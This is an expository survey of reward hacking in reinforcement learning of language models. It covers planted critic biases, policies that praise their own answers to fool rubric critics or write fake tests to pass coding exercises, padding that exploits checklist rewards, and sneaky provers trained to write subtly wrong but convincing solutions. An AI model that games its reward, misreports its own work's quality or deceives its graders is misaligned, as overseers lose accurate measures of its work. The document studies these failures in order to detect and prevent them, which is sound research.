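In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how such a habit spreads in small open models. They fine-tuned the models under a fixed system prompt on answers that all mentioned goblins, then counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and others.

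| Fine-tuning on goblin answers | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Under three other system prompts, on average | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Under the same three, after goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The habit spread widely from the generic prompt and hardly at all from the other three, unless the model had already learned it without a system prompt. With the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap between the training prompt and the others was also large, at 61.9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that all of a model's personas share a default persona, and that habits spread when training changes it.

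The last row of the table resembles what OpenAI describes, since OpenAI's later models learned from text that already contained goblins. But every training answer in the experiment mentioned a goblin, and the models learned by imitation rather than from a reward. Zhao and colleagues did use a reward in a separate experiment, where a policy could pass a programming exercise by writing its own fake test. After training under a prompt for programmers, the policy cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

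OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the instruction tells the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI does not report how often a model trained after all these changes mentions goblins.

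To keep a personality's habits from spreading to other prompts during training, Zhao and colleagues propose penalizing the model when its responses without a system prompt drift from those of the original model. In the experiment with the generic prompt, this penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. Nobody has reported trying the method with a reward for personality.

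### Planting a bias and dating its effects

OpenAI had to work backwards from the habit to the reward. Wang and colleagues, who split a critic's score into quality, bias and noise, worked in the other direction with a test environment called CHERRL. They chose a bias, added it to a critic and watched what the policy learned. The reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5 × *b*

The clean score comes from a normal critic that applies a rubric. A second critic sets *b* to 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 gets 1.1 if it has the feature, which is more than a perfect answer gets without it.

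They tried four features: certain words, such as "empower"; a fixed format; blessing phrases; and self-praise, such as a closing remark that the answer met every requirement. For each feature, they used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B separately on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, which made eight runs.

To date the start of the hacking, Wang and colleagues tracked two quantities:

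- the average gap between the reward and the clean score
- the share of top-scoring responses that contain the feature

Because the bonus is always 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means one response in five receives it. The onset is the first training step at which both quantities, averaged over five steps, reach their thresholds. The team tried twelve combinations of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and took the most common onset. The range from the earliest to the latest onset shows how sharp the change was.

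This rule does not require the clean score to fall, so it marks when the habit spreads, which may happen before any loss of quality.

The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because the policy rarely wrote that way on those tasks. The last column of the table gives the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task.

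| Tasks and planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 |

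Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the medical one. Training with the clean reward alone raised the scores to 33.3 and 47.4. All three biases on VerInstruct left the policy worse than before training. On HealthBench, the policies rewarded for words and blessing phrases still improved slightly, but less than the policy trained with the clean reward.

Self-praise appeared last and did the most damage on both sets of tasks. This agrees with the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, in which the most harmful triggers appeared in worse-than-average answers.

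A general benchmark did not always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 and the policy trained with the clean reward scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge also favors the hacked style, which would mean that it shares the training critic's bias and can't expose it.

The clean critic is also a model. Two of the researchers scored a sample of responses by hand, and their scores differed from the critic's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

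### Why some habits take hold sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the different onsets by whether a feature already accompanies good answers. They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, counting an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5. The counts below are invented, but they give ratios close to two of the real ones.

| | Good answers | Poor answers |
|---|---|---|
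| With self-praise | 10 | 18 |
| Without self-praise | 190 | 182 |
| With a blessing phrase | 60 | 59 |
| Without a blessing phrase | 140 | 141 |

The odds that a good answer contains self-praise are 10 to 190, and the odds for a poor answer are 18 to 182. The ratio of the two is

(10/190) / (18/182) = 0.53

For blessing phrases, the ratio is (60/140) / (59/141) = 1.02. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones.

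When the ratio is high, training for quality also makes the feature more common, so the policy soon receives the bonus often enough to learn from it, whereas a low ratio means that training for quality works against the feature. Within each set of tasks, a higher ratio always went with an earlier onset. On VerInstruct, the ratio was 1.09 for the words (onset at step 116), 0.86 for the format (step 301) and 0.53 for self-praise (step 478). On HealthBench, it was 1.02 for blessing phrases (step 68), 0.91 for the words (step 91) and 0.57 for self-praise (step 460).

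The ratio may not be a good way to compare features across different kinds of task, though. The team repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that features with lower ratios consistently took longer to discover. With a bonus of 0.3, however, the words on HealthBench had a lower ratio than the format on VerInstruct (0.79 versus 0.88) but a much earlier onset (step 133 versus step 316). The results also contradict the team's conclusion with a bonus of 1.0, and support it only with the original bonus.

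The size of the bonus is another reason for doubt. Suppose that good answers in the invented counts have a clean score of 0.8 and poor ones 0.3. Self-praising answers then average 0.48 and the others 0.56. On average, a self-praising answer loses 0.08 in quality but gains a bonus of 0.5, so a low ratio would barely weaken the incentive.

How often the feature appears at the start may matter more than its odds ratio, which does not measure how common the feature is. GRPO can only reinforce self-praise in a group where at least one response contains it. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of hacking in two runs to the feature's rarity, and they note that the favoured words on VerInstruct were already present before the habit developed.

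Once a policy has discovered a bias, how quickly it adopts the rewarded feature seems to depend on how hard that feature is to write. In five of the six hacked runs, all except the fixed format, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. When the team asked the untrained policy for each feature, the policy produced the words in all 300 attempts, blessing phrases in 98.7% and self-praise in 95.0%, but the format in only 66.0%.

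A larger bonus did not make the format spread faster. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This supports the explanation, although the evidence comes from a single difficult feature.

### What planted biases suggest about goblins

Given these findings, a reward was likely to multiply the word "goblin". Any model can easily write it. When responses are meant to be playful, good answers probably also contain more creature metaphors, because playful responses are more likely to use them. OpenAI could calculate the odds ratio from its training records but has not published it.

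The experiment also shows that a policy can pick up a favoured word within about a hundred steps. But Wang and colleagues planted a bonus worth half the range of the clean score, whereas OpenAI's reward may have favoured goblins only slightly. Their runs can't show how a real critic comes to favour a word. They also trained one small model at a time, so they didn't test whether a habit spreads to other system prompts or to later models.

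OpenAI's account has no clean score to compare with the reward, as CHERRL does, so it doesn't show whether quality suffered as the goblins spread. Within the Nerdy personality, a goblin may have been the kind of playful language that the prompt asked for. The clearer fault is that goblins also appeared for users who had not chosen that personality.

### Self-praise that nobody planted

Critics can also reward self-praise without a planted bonus. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University trained policies to answer science questions and used a critic to score the answers against rubrics. One policy began by imitating answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

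One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The critic gave the answer full marks. Another policy wrote out the formulas, and its answer got 0.648.

The team then had the same critic regrade the flagged answers and told it to give no credit for such claims. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers lost an average of about 0.57 (0.426 / 0.752). The true loss is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini, a separate critic that had to quote evidence from the answer, gave policies trained by the same recipe 0.682 and 0.815 on science questions, though those scores may come from other points in training.

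The other policy had written its own answers instead of imitating finished ones, and had learned from the probabilities that the larger model, given the rubric, assigned to each next token. After reinforcement learning with the same critic, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score by 0.005. The critic's weakness was therefore not enough to produce the habit. The first policy had imitated answers that the larger model wrote to satisfy a rubric, which may have taught it to talk about rubrics, and the critic then rewarded this.

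Other researchers have seen the same behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers that fooled the critic.

Chance may also affect which habit a reward multiplies. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the rating as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting policies had different habits. One wrote that it had feelings, another wrote strings of hyphenated words, and a third wrote "a full Band 10/10" about its own work. Zhong calls this a toy project. A critic with clear criteria would leave less room for such differences.

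### Finding the onset in the training log

A developer normally has no separate clean score and doesn't know which feature to look for. For this situation, Wang and colleagues built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing a training log. The log contains the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards at each step, but not the clean scores or the planted features. The agent compares early and late responses, identifies a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears and narrows down the step where it began to spread.

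The team compared it with Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding agent) running on several models, and with a simple monitor that read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps.

| Detector | Total distance from the onsets | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 steps | 0 of 6 |
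| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Simple monitor | 217 steps over three runs | 3 of 6 |

In five of the runs, the detection agent was off by fewer than 8 steps on average. It was off by 82 steps for the fixed format on VerInstruct, but that format spread so gradually that the agent's answer, step 383, is still a plausible starting point. Each search cost about five cents.

Part of the detection agent's lead depends on a single run. Claude Code, using the same model, placed the onset for the favoured words on VerInstruct 104 steps late, while the agent placed it 16 steps late. Over the other five runs, Claude Code was slightly closer, with errors totalling 94 steps against the agent's 104.

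The team tested the detectors only on the six hacked runs, not on the two runs without hacking or on training with the clean score, so we don't know how often the detectors would raise a false alarm. False alarms are a practical concern because style also changes when a policy is really improving.

The agent can find words nobody told it to look for, such as "empower", which it picked out from the log. OpenAI's first check, by contrast, covered goblins only because a researcher had noticed them. But the agent was better at dating a habit than at describing it. For the blessing phrases on HealthBench, it dated the habit 7 steps late with one model and 15 steps late with another, and it described the shortcut as padding with commentary in one case and as growing wordiness in the other. A developer who acted on the latter would have penalised long answers and left the bonus for blessings in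 place.

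## Checklists as reward: gains on the list, losses off it

The critics scored answers against rubrics both in the planted-bias experiments and in the runs where self-praise appeared without being planted. Developers adopted rubrics partly to make critics harder to sway. A critic trained on people's preferences often learns to reward length and formatting, whereas a rubric states what a good answer to each question should contain.

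### Scoring one medical question by hand

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists as a reward for reinforcement learning. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had language models write a list of criteria for each question from a reference answer. A critic then decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

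where c is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. If the list has a single criterion, that the final answer is correct, this is the ordinary outcome reward.

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Pitfall criteria use positive wording, so a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

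One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. In the reference answer, the full correction is 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 because correcting too fast can cause harm. The table shows the list applied to two invented responses. The brief one calculates 780, recommends 150 and explains why. The long one discusses the test results and warns against overcorrection, but still recommends all 780.

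| Criterion | Weight | Brief response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × weight × 0.3 | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | no | yes |
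| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast (pitfall) | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 4.3/5.3 = 0.81 | 2.9/5.3 = 0.55 |

The brief response scores higher, as it should. But the long one still gets more than half the reward despite giving the wrong dose, because meeting minor criteria can make up for failing an essential one. Repeating the test results and calling the acidosis severe would raise the brief response's reward to 1, but would hardly help the doctor who asked.

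Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the critic. They got their best results when they dropped the formula and had the critic read the list and give one overall rating from 1 to 10. Compared with a policy trained on ratings without a list, this policy scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors. It scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may reflect that critic's biases. The smaller gain is more trustworthy because the science questions have an answer key.

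Another experiment, on HealthBench questions, separated the effects of the list and the reference answer. Training on a plain rating gave a score of 23.9%. Showing the critic a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a list written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. A list written from the reference answer gave 35.9%, about the same as a list written by doctors (34.8%). The reference answer alone and the list alone each produced about two-thirds of the full 12-point gain.

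Checklists can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### Checking the critic against a panel

Three of the researchers who introduced rubric rewards later studied how policies game them. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), a Scale AI team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They used a weak critic and a strong critic on each set, for four runs in total. The weak critic was GPT-4o-mini, the same model as in the original experiments, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

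The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel applied the same lists to the same responses but was not used in training. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak critic agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. The strong critic agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

The team checked the panel against about 3,200 judgements by human experts in each field. The table gives macro-F1, which is the average of a judge's F1 on the criteria that experts marked as passed and its F1 on those they marked as failed.

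| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak critic) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong critic) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, counting only unanimous rejections as fails | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agrees with the experts about as well as human graders agree with each other in other studies. It agrees with them clearly better than the weak critic does, but only about as well as the strong critic. Where the panel and the strong critic disagree, experts might often side with the critic. The check also used other lists and responses from older GPT-4 models, so it shows that the panel can grade by rubric in general, but doesn't test it on the responses from these training runs.

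### How much new credit is false

A rising reward can combine real improvement with critic errors. To separate them, the team looked at what the policy had just gained. Every 25 training steps, they compared the critic's marks on 300 test questions with its marks at the previous check. A criterion is newly credited if the critic passes it now but didn't before. The exploitation rate is

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

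Suppose the critic has begun to credit four criteria with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and all three panel members reject the second and the fourth. The rate is (3 + 1)/10 = 40%. If one member accepts the second criterion, it no longer counts and the rate drops to 10%, so the rule tends to undercount false credit.

| Critic | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
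| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The starting levels probably reflect the weak critic's ordinary errors, since the policy had not had much time to learn to exploit them. The rise is better evidence of hacking. The share of false credit could also rise if real improvements ran out, but the team reports that the amount of false credit rose too. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

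Some of the false credit under the strong critic may be the panel's error, since the critic and the panel agree equally well with experts. Each of the four runs used only one random seed, so small differences between them could be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a large rise that recurred at three policy sizes, though.

The policy trained with the weak critic improved at first. Its average reward from the panel on medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Its HealthBench score, which GPT-4.1 graded using the doctors' criteria, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper says a quarter). The weak critic's own reward kept rising to the end, even as both scores fell. With the strong critic, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed close to it.

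### Three kinds of critic error

The team collected 53,447 cases of false credit and sorted them into three kinds. The examples below are invented and use the bicarbonate list.

- Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0% of cases): the critic passes a criterion when the response meets only some of its parts. The long response shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 but never notes a lower dose, and the critic passes it anyway.
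- Treating implicit content as explicit (34.6%): the critic fills in something the response leaves out. A response recommends 150 mEq without giving a reason, and the critic credits it with explaining why the correction should be partial.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%): the critic accepts a related statement in place of the required one. A response says to start bicarbonate promptly, and the critic credits it with recommending 150 mEq over four hours.

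The first error alone would raise the long response's reward from 0.55 to 0.68. Clear instructions should prevent this kind of error. The grading prompt required critics to pass a criterion only if the response met all its parts, yet in about a third of all cases the critic passed a response that met one required condition and missed another.

The weak critic gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy only had to write more text that came close to meeting a criterion. It didn't need to discover an odd phrase, as the policy in the planted-bias experiments did. Language models described and sorted the cases, so the proportions are approximate.

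### When the critic is right and the list is incomplete

Even a perfect critic can reward only what is on the list. To measure this second failure, the team compared the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong critic to the original model's answers on 500 questions. The three panel members judged each pair with the list and again without it.

With the list, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. (The paper's table of majority votes, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%.) The judges without the list also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

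| Dimension | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Even without the checklist, the judges' instructions may have favoured the original model, whose answers averaged about 2,100 characters, compared with 5,800 after training. Two of the five dimensions, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding directly. The judges were also told to score a response that lists many items with several errors below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The fall in factual correctness is more worrying, though the judges had no reference answers to check against, and no human readers compared the two sets of answers.

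The preference was much weaker on HealthBench questions. By the paper's counts of majority votes, excluding ties, the judges without a list preferred the original on 57% of these questions, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating also fell less with the strong critic (0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science) than with the weak one (2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science).

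The team suspects that the lists reward adding content and do little to penalise errors. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the total weight, and those that reward the absence of errors or other faults carried only 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

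*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints a list from the same collection, RubricHub, that shows how this can encourage long answers. The question asks for the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a common childhood injury. A good answer could be one sentence: it usually happens between the ages of one and four, most often at two or three. On a plain reading, that sentence would meet four of the list's 16 criteria. Others reward a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two medical names for the injury that each appear at least twice. One criterion rewards brevity, but an answer that ignores it and meets the other 15 scores far higher than the single sentence.

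A list like this also rewards guessing. Suppose the policy has a 30% chance of correctly guessing a fact with a weight of 2. Writing the guess adds 0.6 to the expected total, and a wrong guess loses no points unless another criterion penalises false statements. Even then, a yes-or-no criterion can apply its penalty only once, so false statements after the first don't lower the score further.

The team's measurements are consistent with this explanation. When the policy met more presence criteria on a question, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of false claims hardly changed with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims. These are only correlations, and the team didn't train a policy on rebalanced lists to test the cause.

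Adding pitfalls to the lists may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls, their policy's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The one pitfall on the bicarbonate list is also just another presence criterion, because when worded positively it rewards mentioning a risk.

### Knowing when to stop

Calling three frontier models to check every criterion is expensive, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. It is called the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the list in its prompt. The team then computes how probable the policy makes those same answers with and without the list:

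gap = average log-probability per token without the list − average with the list

If the averages are −0.9 without the list and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the list as it would with it.

Answers written with the list are a useful target because the panel scores them much higher. Before any training, the medical policy received a panel reward of 0.75 with the list in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak critic never raised the reward without the list above 0.38.

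In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). The gap peaked, at its closest to zero, within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, whereas the critic's reward peaked at or near the end of training. Stopping at the gap's peak recovers only a little panel reward, however. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak critic, it lowered panel reward by at most 0.13% compared with the best possible stopping point, while stopping at the critic's peak lowered it by 0.45% to 1.81%.

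The gap addresses critic error but can't show that the list is incomplete, because the list defines the target. With the strong critic in medicine, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training. A developer who relied on it would have kept the final policy, even though judges without the list rated that policy below the original model.

### Changing the criteria at every step

Rubric Dropout, from August 2026, also addresses critic error. At each training step, it leaves out a random share of the criteria for each question and computes the usual reward from the rest. It scores all the responses in a GRPO group on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

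The method is meant to weaken shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion. Suppose one response leads its group by meeting one criterion with a weight of 4, and another by meeting four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both have an average lead of 2. But the first response's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The single-criterion response therefore gets a noisier signal, which should slow learning. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this argument as motivation rather than an established mechanism.

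They trained Qwen policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, again using GPT-4o-mini as the critic, and tested them on HealthBench's hard questions and on ResearchQA, a science benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge. The table gives the judge's scores for the largest policy.

| | Medicine, all criteria | Medicine, half left out | Science, all criteria | Science, half left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
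| Best score during training | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria the critic wrongly credits | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the policy trained with dropout still fell from 69.8% to about 53% by step 600. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the dropout run's average late in training. A developer who can check the policy periodically with a reference judge would gain more by stopping early than by using dropout, which is mainly useful when the developer can't tell when to stop.

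The gain of 7.0 points in science is the strongest result, and dropout also helped both smaller policies there. The medical results are less certain. The largest medical gain was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter policy, which scored 26.2% with half the criteria left out and 23.2% with all of them. But a second run with half left out scored only 23.1%. Almost all the other settings were run just once.

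Similar criteria can weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the shared reward disappears 50% of the time. It improved on ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across both fields and all three sizes. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from comparing with the weaker of two runs, and it shrinks to less than one point when both runs of each method are averaged.

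None of this adds anything to an incomplete list. The reference judge also scored answers by lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropout makes answers more accurate or concise in ways the lists leave out.

### Attacking the list before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) revises the list itself. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a critic gives the answer full marks and another model confirms a serious defect, a repair model revises the list. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

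In one example, the question is what the capital of France is, and the only criterion on the list is that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a check on the city's location. The repair model must also limit each criterion to a single requirement. This should reduce the first kind of critic error too, since a criterion with only one part can't be half passed.

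The team tested the lists by using them to choose the better of two responses. Across nine test sets, accuracy averaged 77.09% with the repaired lists, 73.97% with the best other method, and 70.11% with lists that a model wrote in one attempt. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement didn't come from much longer lists.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three Qwen policies with GRPO on 2,000 general questions. The repaired lists gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods. On the 7-billion-parameter policy, another method scored slightly higher on two uncorrected measures, but RubricArmor scored highest when the benchmarks corrected for length or style. They consider this indirect evidence against reward hacking, because padding and heavy formatting are common ways to game a checklist.

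These benchmarks compare whole answers without using the training lists, and even the policies trained on unrepaired lists mostly improved on them. That differs from the Scale AI result in medicine, and it suggests that training on a list doesn't always make answers worse by other standards. But each policy had only about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 questions, at 128 questions per update), whereas in the Scale AI run with the weak critic, the HealthBench score was still rising at step 200. No one has yet tested the repaired lists over the hundreds of steps in which the other policies declined.

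## Rewarding readable reasoning, and the case for leaving it ungraded

A checklist rewards an answer for its content, but a developer can also reward reasoning for being easy to check. This matters most when the policy is better at a task than the people judging its work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) call this property legibility, and in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* they studied whether training could produce it.

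OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) first trained a policy only on the final answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The policy became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained policy's solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the policy couldn't reliably solve, where a reader most needs to spot mistakes.

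### A strong writer and a weak checker

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues had the policy play a game against a much weaker critic, pretrained with about a thousandth of the policy's compute. The policy's goal is to write solutions that the critic accepts, and the prompt tells it whether to play a helpful role, in which the solutions should be correct, or a sneaky role, in which they should be wrong.

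In each round, the critic first learns from an answer key to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the policy then trains against that critic in both roles. Both models restart from their original parameters in the next round, but the critic's training examples include the latest sneaky solutions, so tricks that worked before should stop working.

The policy's reward depends on V′, the critic's score for a solution minus the average score of its batch. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that suits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions.

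| Solution | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Right but hard to follow | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and obviously flawed | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that is hard to follow earns less than a wrong but fairly convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way to put convincing the critic ahead of being correct. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the critic did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the critic could tell them apart without judging the mathematics.

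With the first reward, the sneaky policy needed more and more training steps to fool the critic, and its mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky policy wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and got 75. The arithmetic in the round 3 solution is correct, so a reader has to compare the solution with the question to find the error.

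The helpful policy's solutions became easier for the contractors to judge from round to round. By the end, they could check the solutions as well as before training, and the policy was much more accurate. The contractors took no part in the training, so they served as a reference judge, and their results suggest that the policy had not merely learned to get high scores from a small model. But the experiment covered only easy problems with fairly standard solutions, and 45-second checks measure one narrow kind of legibility.

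This came with lower accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the policy solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the policy trained only on answers. OpenAI describes the result as half the improvement that training on answers alone would bring.

The size of the critic also mattered. When the critic had a ten-thousandth of the policy's computation, training was unstable and the final policy was weak and hard to follow. When the critic was as large as the policy, the policy became accurate but not legible. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

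In another version, they dropped the roles and rewarded the policy only for the critic's score. The policy drove the score up until its own accuracy fell below 20%, and the team then ended the round and added the policy's solutions to the critic's training data. The collapse generally took longer in later rounds, and some critics eventually lasted 8,000 training steps, while the fixed step critics had failed within a few hundred. However, retraining the critic each round required an answer key, and in a flawed pilot study people found the resulting solutions no easier to judge.

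### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek rewarded a simpler kind of readability. R1-Zero, the first version of R1, occasionally mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For R1, the team added a language-consistency reward:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

If 30 words of a 200-word chain of thought are in Chinese and the target language is English, the reward is 170/200 = 0.85. The team added this directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning problems and general prompts.

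To measure how the language reward affected performance, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the mixing under control, while performance was comparable in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies the loss on the grounds that people prefer output they can read.

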